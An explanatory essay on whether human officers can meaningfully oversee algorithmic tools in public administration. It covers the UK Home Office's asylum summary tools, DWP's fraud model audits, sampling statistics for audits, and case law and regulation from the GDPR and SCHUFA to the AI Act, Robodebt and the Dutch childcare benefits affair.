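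An agency can rerun an old case much more easily if its model is retrained in batches, because the model stays the same between trainings and the agency can keep each version. A model that learns continuously may give a different answer to the same case a week later, so the agency would have to save the model's state at the time of every decision.

Agencies can fail to preserve these records even when they mean to. Amsterdam was unusually open, and its project was small, well documented and only a few years old. Yet when the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the corrected model also differed somewhat from those in its own bias report, although the conclusions were the same.

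The record of a decision may show the officer's part but not the model's. A team leader at the Danish lab said that if a company took the agency to court over its forced closure, the agency would legally have to present only the officer's decision, because an officer always makes it. The lab wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution too. Otherwise an investigator could read a reasonable decision and never learn that a faulty flag had brought the case to the officer's attention.

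Outside firms can make this harder. When Amnesty International investigated the algorithms that Denmark's welfare authorities use to detect fraud, the IT company NNIT cited confidentiality and gave no further details of its contract with the authorities, according to an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Agencies can best secure access to a model's old versions and logs before they sign such a contract, when they have more bargaining power than they will after a complaint arrives.

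## Audits that check many outputs together

Suppose a model flags 12% of benefit claims from one group and 8% from another, although fraud is equally common in both. An officer could carefully review every flagged claim and never notice the difference, because a claimant's file doesn't contain other people's results. Finding it requires an audit, in which someone checks many outputs or decisions together.

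The table gives a hypothetical example of this with 1,000 claims from each group. In each group, 40 claims are fraudulent and the model finds 20 of them.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 |
| Rightly flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 25% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 10.4% | 6.3% |

The audit has to include enough claims to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 1,000 claims from each group, the margin of error on the four-point gap is about 2.6 points either way, so the gap is very probably real. With 100 from each group, the margin is about eight points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

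### The pilot of the Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers officers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country by searching the Home Office's policy notes. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

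The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools run between May and December 2024. In the summary pilot, 60 officers had summaries and 15 did not in the first phase, and 45 had them and 15 did not in the second. Officers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript. Officers with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The officers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices for their availability rather than to represent the whole service.

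Specialists read every summary before an officer saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants, but it also meant that the pilot couldn't test how many of the rejected summaries the officers would have caught. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the summaries, but this result applies only to summaries that a specialist had passed.

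Critics also often quote the pilot's finding that 23% of officers were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this was apparently six officers. The 5% who weren't confident in the search tool's accuracy were two people out of 39. None of the officers interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often can't tell what influenced them.

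The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and then carrying out a full evaluation.

### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave the search tool to all its asylum officers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. That month an MP asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching officers. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, said that the tool was only an aid, that officers had to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that existing quality checks covered whether they had considered every document. Norris did not mention specialists reading the summaries first, as they had in the pilot.

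In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that the Home Office doesn't require officers to check the tools' outputs against the original material. This doesn't quite contradict Norris, since officers must read the whole transcript but could do so without comparing it with the summary.

In October 2026, Open Rights Group reported that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit. It called for both the summary tool and the search tool to be suspended. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* says that Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped. In an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister had promised that testing would continue and said that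 the Home Office logs every question officers put to the tool. An auditor could therefore still draw a random sample of these questions and compare the tool's answers with the policy notes.

According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the Home Office explains the lack of an independent audit by saying that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Because the tools are in use across the whole service, their early stage is a better reason to start an audit soon than to wait. Waiting would be reasonable if only a few officers had them.

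### Forty-five failures in 203 summaries

The 0.3% figure comes from 203 summaries that specialists checked after the rollout. Illingworth traces the results to the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Of these summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail, or that a checker flags, go to a second review. The second reviewers looked at 56 and failed 30.

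Electronic Immigration Network quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that 22% of the sample failed at the first stage and 15% at the second, both "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The arithmetic is right (45 and 30 out of 203), but the two checks used different definitions of failure.

In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. In the later checks, a summary fails if the specialist doesn't find it useful for getting oriented in the case, or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't make it fail. A specialist could still call a summary useless because of what it left out, so Illingworth goes slightly too far in concluding that an omission can't fail a summary. Still, the written standard for omissions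 is looser than the pilot's, while usefulness is a new ground for failure, so the figures can't show whether the summaries have got worse.

The specialists also disagreed among themselves. If all 45 of the first failures went to the second review, as the procedure implies, the second reviewers passed at least 15 of them.

Chance adds more uncertainty. If a share p of a random sample of n summaries fails, the usual 95% margin of error is

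1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For 45 failures in 203 summaries, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the failure rate among all summaries could be from 16% to 28%. Counting only the 30 that failed the second review gives a range of 10% to 20%. If the pilot produced about 370 summaries, which is a guess from the number of cases logged, its failure rate could be from 6% to 12%. That overlaps with the range from the stricter count, so on that count the increase might be mostly chance. These estimates assume that the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random.

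The 0.3% is a rough estimate. The Home Office hasn't said how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate is based on four months of its average caseload, 17,515 cases a month. The true share is probably higher, because the tool only became operational on 27 April and some of those cases may not have needed a summary. But the share matters less than it seems, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size. A random sample of 203 would be nearly as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000.

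The better criticism is that 203 summaries are too few to compare groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raised the question of how the pilot's errors were distributed by nationality and language. If the later sample had included 20 summaries for each of ten nationalities, each nationality's margin of error would have been about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 740 summaries per nationality.

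Officers can also report bad summaries to an email inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries by then, a failure rate of 15% would mean 1,500 faulty ones. So either officers noticed very few of the faults, or they noticed them and didn't report them. The number of reports doesn't show which, though whether officers notice faults is the most important thing to know about their review.

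### Checking a summary takes the time it saved

An officer can check a summary thoroughly only by reading the transcript, which saves no time. In the pilot, reading the transcript without a summary took about 72 minutes. An officer who trusts the summary and skims the transcript saves 23 minutes but may miss something important that the summary left out.

The Home Office says that the summaries save time and that officers still read everything. Illingworth replies that the summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. Officers could save some time while still reading the full transcript, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. Officers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and an officer who conducted the interview also remembers it. But the pilot's figures don't show how much of the 23 minutes saved came from faster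 reading and how much from skipped pages.

It is also unclear whether the saved minutes have led to faster decisions. Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group found about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month since April 2026 than a year earlier, and a 29% longer average wait between interview and decision. Many other things could explain this, such as staff leaving, so it isn't evidence that the tools slowed anyone down.

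The summaries don't show where in the transcript each statement comes from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officers told the Home Office that they saved little time because these references were missing. Page references would let an officer check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but they wouldn't reveal an omission.

Applicants could spot an omission in the summary faster than anyone else. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that it used AI. Sending the summary to the applicant or their lawyer would take the officer hardly any time and seems the easiest improvement to make.

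An audit avoids the dilemma because only a sample needs a thorough check. If a specialist takes 72 minutes per summary, checking 740 of them takes about 890 hours. If each of 70,000 summaries saves an officer 23 minutes, the total saving is about 26,800 hours, and the audit would use only about 3% of it. Reaching the same precision for each of ten nationalities would use about a third. That is a large share, but the Home Office could start with the two or three languages in which it most expects errors.

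### Fairness audits of a welfare model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has gone further than the Home Office in auditing one of its models. People who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and the model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. It sends the riskiest requests to an officer, who approves or refuses them.

According to the government's public record of the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP mixes some randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones. It doesn't tell officers the score or even that a model referred the case, so they can't defer to the score. The random requests also give DWP results for people whom the model hadn't flagged and officials had no reason to suspect. Rotterdam's training data probably lacked such results.

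DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Many of its flags could still be wrong. For example, if officers refused 5% of the random requests and 15% of the flagged ones, 85% of the flagged claimants would have been entitled to their money. The harm to them is fairly small, since the median delay for a flagged request that an officer approves is one day. But a day may matter to someone with no money for food.

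DWP's fairness assessment, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often officers then refused the flagged ones. When the model flags a group more often, DWP treats it as a good sign if officers also refuse a higher share of that group's flagged requests. The first group in the table above would fail this test, because the model flags it more often but a smaller share of those flags are right. DWP found the same pattern for some age groups over 44 and decided to retrain the model.

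The results for people who aren't UK nationals are harder to interpret. The model flagged them more often than it flagged UK nationals. According to one part of the assessment, officers refused their flagged requests at an equivalent rate, but another part lists them among the groups whose flags were less likely to be correct.

Even if the rate were equivalent, the model could wrongly flag more people in one group than in the other. Suppose it flags 12% of one group and 8% of another, and a quarter of the flags are right in both. Out of every 1,000 requests, it then wrongly flags 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. Fraud may be more common in the first group, or the model may pick out that group more readily. DWP's two measures can't distinguish these explanations, but the random requests could if there are enough of them, because they show how often officers refuse people from each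 group before the model selects any requests.

DWP counts a flag as correct if the officer refused the payment. The assessment also describes the officer as the "ultimate safeguard" against the model's mistakes. The officer's decision is therefore used both to correct the model and to measure its accuracy, so the audit can't find officers' own mistakes. If officers tend to refuse people with unfamiliar foreign documents, the flags on those people will look more accurate. Hiding the score doesn't prevent this, because the bias would come from the officer. To find those mistakes, DWP would need someone to re-examine a sample of refusals and approvals using later evidence.

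The assessment also measures only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The newer assessment didn't measure disability, so it doesn't show whether that disparity has gone away.

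DWP took some time to publish any of this. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, Public Law Project complains that DWP at first told Parliament only that its results raised no "immediate concerns". The earlier analysis came out through a freedom of information request. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible nationality bias in the model and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

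In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may be accurate if an officer's check on an advance doesn't count as an investigation.

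These figures will matter more if DWP extends its use of models. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. Having staff decide may protect claimants from wrongly losing benefit, but someone the model picks unfairly still has to go through the review before an officer clears them. The most useful figure for DWP to publish from this test would be the share of honest claimants in each group who were reviewed.

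### Testing the officers as well as the model

DWP's assessment mostly examines the model and the Home Office's checks examine the summaries, but neither measures how well officers catch mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that audits of fraud detection should also look at how staff use a tool's outputs. An agency can do this in several ways, each of which tests something different.

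Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for officers to decide without the model. The Home Office could withhold the summary in 2,000 randomly chosen asylum cases and compare them with 2,000 others decided with it. If officers granted asylum in 45% of the first set and 40% of the second, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the summaries would very probably be changing outcomes. The comparison wouldn't show which decisions were right. Officers would spend about 770 more hours on the cases than if they had the summaries, but they would also stay in practice at reading transcripts.

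**Planting known errors.** The Home Office could test its officers on closed files using real errors, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Its specialists rejected 9% of the pilot's summaries and have rejected at least 30 more since. It could mix these with sound summaries and give them, along with the transcripts, to officers who don't know the cases. If officers caught 60 out of 100 faulty summaries, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if each officer reviewed several of them. That would be precise enough to distinguish an office that catches most faults from one that catches few.

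**Sampling overrides and approvals.** Re-examining real decisions avoids the artificiality of a test, but the results for one person are very imprecise. Suppose an auditor re-examines 200 of the 895 outputs that Omar, the careful imaginary officer, accepted, and finds nine mistakes. The true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, or about 20 to 75 of the 895. Given his 60 correct overrides, his hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If a manager ranked officers on such samples, the rankings would mostly reflect luck. Pooling the results of a whole office gives a much better estimate.

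**Timing approvals.** An agency can also log how long officers spend on each document. If officers in the pilot needed about 72 minutes to read a transcript, an officer who regularly closes one after five minutes can't be reading all of it. Timings are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A quick officer may have interviewed the applicant that morning, and a slow one may have taken a break. Officers who know they are being timed can also leave the file open. Timings are therefore best used to choose which decisions to re-examine, or to find offices where nobody has time to review anything. In a borders inspectorate survey of asylum officers, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality. In an office with those priorities, an officer who averages five minutes may be working quickly to meet targets.

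### When the auditors disagree about the right answer

Almost all of these methods depend on somebody knowing which outputs or decisions were right. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) shows how uncertain that can be. The report, by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covers the quality of asylum decisions in general.

The Home Office aims to check 2% of these decisions. For the year to October 2025, it calculated that 62% were satisfactory, while the inspectors calculated 54%, and the two figures couldn't be reconciled. The inspectors' figure is based on about 3,000 decisions, which gives a margin of error of less than 2 points, so the gap must come mainly from the records or the way of counting. Senior staff also assess the checkers' work, and found only 38% of it satisfactory. In the year to March 2025, which included the AI pilots, the figure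 was 28%. The pilots' finding that the tools had no effect on decision quality relied on the same system of checks.

An agency can also change a result by changing its definitions. The Home Office planned to describe decisions with significant or critical errors as "correct decisions with errors", as long as the outcome was probably right. By the inspectors' figures, this would raise the share of decisions counted as correct from 54% to 94% without any officer deciding a case differently. Engstrom and Ho describe a similar case in Sunnyvale, a Californian city famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it dropped the overall measure.

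There may be no way to establish whether an asylum decision was correct. Home Office specialists reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence to support them. Tuckett infers that these decisions were likely to be incorrect, but applicants with too little evidence on file may still have been in danger at home. Appeals provide a second opinion, but only on refusals that somebody challenged.

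Auditors can check generated summaries more reliably because they can compare each one with the transcript. Two specialists should be able to agree on whether an applicant said that soldiers came to the house. They may still disagree about whether it matters that the summary left this out, which could be one reason the second reviewers overturned so many of the failures the first reviewers had marked.

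An audit can also miss tools that aren't on its list. Tuckett found evidence that officers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for this work. Checking every output of the two approved tools would not reveal those uses.

Even a very good audit mainly helps people whose cases come later. Retraining DWP's model does nothing for a claimant the old version flagged. If an officer refuses a claim in May and a specialist finds in July that the summary left out a threat, the applicant benefits only if someone reopens the case. Most applicants with faulty summaries will not be in the audit sample.

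This is a difficulty for proposals that rely heavily on audits for accountability. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) suggests that courts should concentrate on verifying that agencies have audited their AI systems against established standards, partly because one evaluation can serve many decisions. That would take far less work than examining every case. But a tool could pass an audit with 95% of its summaries accurate, and an applicant whose summary is among the other 5% would still need an officer to read the transcript.

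## What courts, inquiries and statutes require of the officer

Legislators worried about a model's mistakes usually require a person to take part in the decision. Green surveyed 41 such policies from around the world, including statutes, official guidance and documents about American risk scores.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Another fourteen, including Allegheny County's statements about its screening tool, stress that officers keep their discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word exactly, but together they suggest that an officer should understand how the model works, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

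Green argues that all these policies assume an ability most people lack, and the experiments described earlier largely support him on predictive outputs. An agency can also easily get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Such a ban doesn't cover many of the most disputed tools, such as risk scores in courts and child protection, because an official already makes the final decision.

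Human review can also shift blame from the people who built or chose a system to the officers who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen the system. An agency can praise a model's accuracy when it adopts it and blame the officer when something goes wrong.

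Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court required the scores to come with a written list of concerns about the tool, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless.

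That reading seems a little harsh. The court could consistently hold that a score may be one consideration among several and that it made no difference in Loomis's case. But the written warning is a weak safeguard, because it doesn't tell judges which scores are wrong. Like the warning from Ruth's manager, it may only make them more suspicious of every score.

### Green's alternative and the replies to it

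Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would move the burden from the officer to the agency. Legislators would ban some uses of models. For any other high-stakes use, the agency would have to show in writing how much the decision depends on individual discretion, and how accurate and fair the model is.

If the decision needs little discretion and the model is trustworthy, the model can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the model is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with an officer reviewing each output. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the model improves their decisions. Green would test whether it does, first on laypeople and then on officers, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case for using the model. City departments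 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Amsterdam did much of what Green proposes with Smart Check and dropped the model when the pilot exposed its faults, which supports the proposal. But the Participation Council, which had opposed the model, could only advise, whereas Green would have required someone to approve it.

One reply to Green is that leaving decisions to people until the evidence comes in isn't neutral. Amsterdam's officers had biases too, and they went back to selecting applications when the pilot ended. Green says rejecting a model doesn't have to mean keeping the status quo, but an agency with a backlog may have no other plan ready.

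Besides catching errors, human review can give a claimant someone who will listen to their explanation and an official who answers for the result. These are good reasons to keep an officer, but they don't justify telling the public that the officer will catch the model's mistakes.

The evidence has also changed since 2022. The Colorado trial suggests that officers can make better decisions when they have a score, even if they can't see how it is calculated. This finding counts against Green's pessimism about officers, but the trial is the kind of evaluation he wants agencies to rely on.

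### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency that wants to use a model can therefore look for a statute that permits automation, or it can involve an officer.

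The EU's Court of Justice made the second option harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored them. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, wouldn't have to give one.

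The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose officers nearly always follow a score from a vendor or another department. Poland's employment service, where some managers forbade advisers to change a jobseeker's category, would have been a plausible example.

The court did not say what percentage would count as "strongly", but in SCHUFA's case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Green notes that some regulators' guidance also treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Agreement is a poor test on its own, because Anna, the imaginary reviewer with a very accurate model, would agree with it so often that she would seem to be approving its outputs without checking them.

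### What regulators count as meaningful

European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (AP), turns this into practical questions for agencies. The AP asks whether officers can consider facts the model doesn't use. For example, a model may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. The AP also asks how many cases officers must assess each day and whether they have a way to correct the data. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change it in the system.

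The AP also says that an officer should have at least a general understanding of how the model reaches its results. Otherwise the officer would essentially have to redo the whole assessment, and the model would save the agency little work. If a decision needs deep knowledge of both the subject and the model, the AP suggests giving it to a team.

The EDPS is stricter about reliance, though it describes its paper as practical guidance, not legal interpretation. If officers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the agency to presume that the process is automated and set up oversight accordingly. It cites HART, a tool that Durham police deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided whether a suspect could join a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the rating. Following it often doesn't prove that they had stopped using their own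 judgment, so the presumption is perhaps most useful as a reason to re-examine a sample of the decisions.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Parliament didn't define "meaningful" further, but it allowed ministers to do so by regulation.

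Failing the test matters less in the UK than in the EU. A UK agency may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as it tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. The law is stricter about sensitive data, such as religion, health and ethnic origin, which asylum files are very likely to contain.

### What the agency has to explain

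An Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to know which procedure and principles were actually used to turn their personal data into the result of that check. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

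This right belongs to the person affected, and officers benefit only indirectly. An agency that can produce such an explanation for a claimant could easily show it to the officer too. The GDPR also guarantees the explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. Oddly, this means a claimant can demand an account of how the model worked when the officer's review is a formality, but may get only the officer's reasons when the review is meaningful, even if the model influenced those reasons a good deal.

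Caputo describes how American administrative law has long relied on agencies to keep records and give reasons, so that courts can review their decisions without matching their expertise. Such duties usually cover the grounds for the decision, not the workings of every tool that contributed to it.

Dutch law goes further. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered AERIUS, software that authorities used to calculate nitrogen pollution when granting permits. It ruled that authorities that base decisions on such software must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind it without being asked. An official's written reasons for a permit could not replace this disclosure, because they depended on figures that objectors could not check.

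### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use for benefits, policing and asylum. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

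An officer can do all this without being able to trace the model's calculation. For example, the Douglas County officers who misread the scores needed the percentages on the screen and a list of inputs, not the model's weights.

Article 26 also requires agencies to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute. In the earlier example of a Danish company that complains eight months after a flag, the agency could already have deleted the log, unless another law required keeping it.

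Article 86 partly fills the gap in the GDPR. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the high-risk system's role in it and the main elements of the decision, even if an officer made the decision. This should at least stop an agency from presenting the officer's reasons as the full explanation.

Agencies have more time to prepare than the Act originally allowed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems in Chapter III, which includes Articles 14 and 26. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those obligations were due to apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which cover most of the decisions discussed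 here. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its original date of August 2026 may still stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and people may find it hard to use before the main rules on those systems apply.

### How much an officer has to ask

English law has an older rule that could apply directly to officers. In the Tameside case of 1976, a minister had tried to overrule a council's plans for its schools. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

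Some lawyers argue that this duty covers officers who rely on a model they know little about. Suppose a supervisor orders an investigation mainly because a family scored 19. Because the supervisor is treating the score as evidence, it seems reasonable to expect them to know what it predicts, how often families with that score come to harm, and which important facts the model leaves out. On this view, the duty is mainly to know how reliable the model is and where it fails, because knowing the weights in its formula would add little.

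The argument is sound, but it is largely untested, and the duty to inquire is not very demanding. Courts generally let the decision-maker choose how far to inquire, and step in only if the choice was irrational. An officer with six minutes per case and an official guide to the score would probably meet that duty. An agency that wrote a misleading guide might be more open to legal challenge.

A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling more firmly supports putting the duty on the agency. South Wales Police used facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The manufacturer kept details of the training data confidential. The court held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officers' checks didn't make up for this, partly because people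 also make mistakes when recognising faces.

Officers could check each match, but the court still wanted the force to investigate the software for bias between groups, which checking individual matches can't reveal.

### Canada's officers are deliberately not told

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a model to sort visitor visa applications. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department's tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. The model approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, can reverse the eligibility finding, and makes the final decision. Officers fully review all other applications.

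*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's impact assessment and an outside review of the model, which is a decision tree. The reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Yet IRCC doesn't show officers the model's rules or analysis, so that these won't influence them. The model is therefore a black box to officers, even though IRCC is right, in the usual technical sense, that it doesn't use black-box technology to decide applications.

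This arrangement is a good one for applications that the model doesn't approve. The officer has the full application and no score to defer to, much like DWP's officers, who don't know why they received a request. IRCC's officers may still guess something from receiving an application, since the routine ones go elsewhere, but IRCC says that officers approve most of the applications they receive too.

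Officer review works less well for the applications the model approves. An officer can reverse a mistaken approval, but is supposed to be checking something else and doesn't know which kinds of mistake to look for. IRCC relies on routine checks of the model to find these errors.

Canadian courts have so far accepted that officers may decide in this way. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer refused a man a work permit, and he complained about the department's use of software. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable on the record, regardless of any part artificial intelligence had played.

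An officer's own reasons can still be poor. Das and colleagues quote an online post about someone who had C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours and received a refusal citing insufficient finances. Applicants refused this way turn to strangers on Reddit to guess what the officer wanted. Nothing in the post suggests that a model caused the refusal, and knowing the triage rules would probably not have helped.

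### Human review as a way out of stricter rules

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact", according to Caputo. Under the government's policy, a use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Such uses require an impact assessment, adequate staff training and a chance for the people affected to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

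*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps several tools out of this category on the grounds that staff don't fully rely on their outputs. One of these tools is surveillance towers whose software alerts border agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the software merely reports the presence of something it was trained to detect.

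Froude, who works for an advocacy group, argues that nobody can see an output and then judge independently of it. If so, almost any tool would count as high-impact, including a spelling checker for asylum letters. The point about the towers is stronger. Agents can't watch the whole border, so they go where there are alerts. They may well judge each person they meet for themselves, but they never see the people the software didn't flag.

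DHS's argument also doesn't fit the wording very well. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one, so showing that staff consider other things isn't enough. A similar argument is tempting under the AI Act, which exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do only preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most risk scores should stay under the stricter rules. The builder of a tool that summarises interviews would have a better chance of arguing that it does only preparatory work.

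If involving an officer exempts an agency from testing its model, the rules discourage the tests that would show whether the officer's review works.

### Simple systems that staff could not question

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a claimant didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

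Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging their earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person appears to have failed to report A$13,000 of income. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people by averaging income this way.

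Officers used to investigate such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme removed most of that work and left claimants to disprove the debt. The Royal Commission that reported on it in 2023 found that lawyers in one department had advised as early as 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had warned her superiors in 2017 that the system was producing debts people didn't owe. The scheme continued until 2019.

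Explaining the model would not have helped, since Taylor already understood it. She needed the power to stop it, or a manager who would. A court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato, ended in 2019 with the government accepting that an average was not enough to establish a debt. By that standard, an officer who approved a debt based only on an average lacked adequate evidence, however well they understood the arithmetic.

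The model in the Dutch childcare benefits affair was harder to follow. The tax authority used it from 2013 to select benefit applications for checking, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officers who reviewed the highest-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality discriminatory.

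However, much of the damage happened after the selection. Officials interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, and until 2019 the Council of State agreed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax authority, recommended compensating one group of parents, but her superiors disregarded her advice. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 blamed parliament, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority. An explanation of the scores might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but officers would still have applied the same harsh rule.

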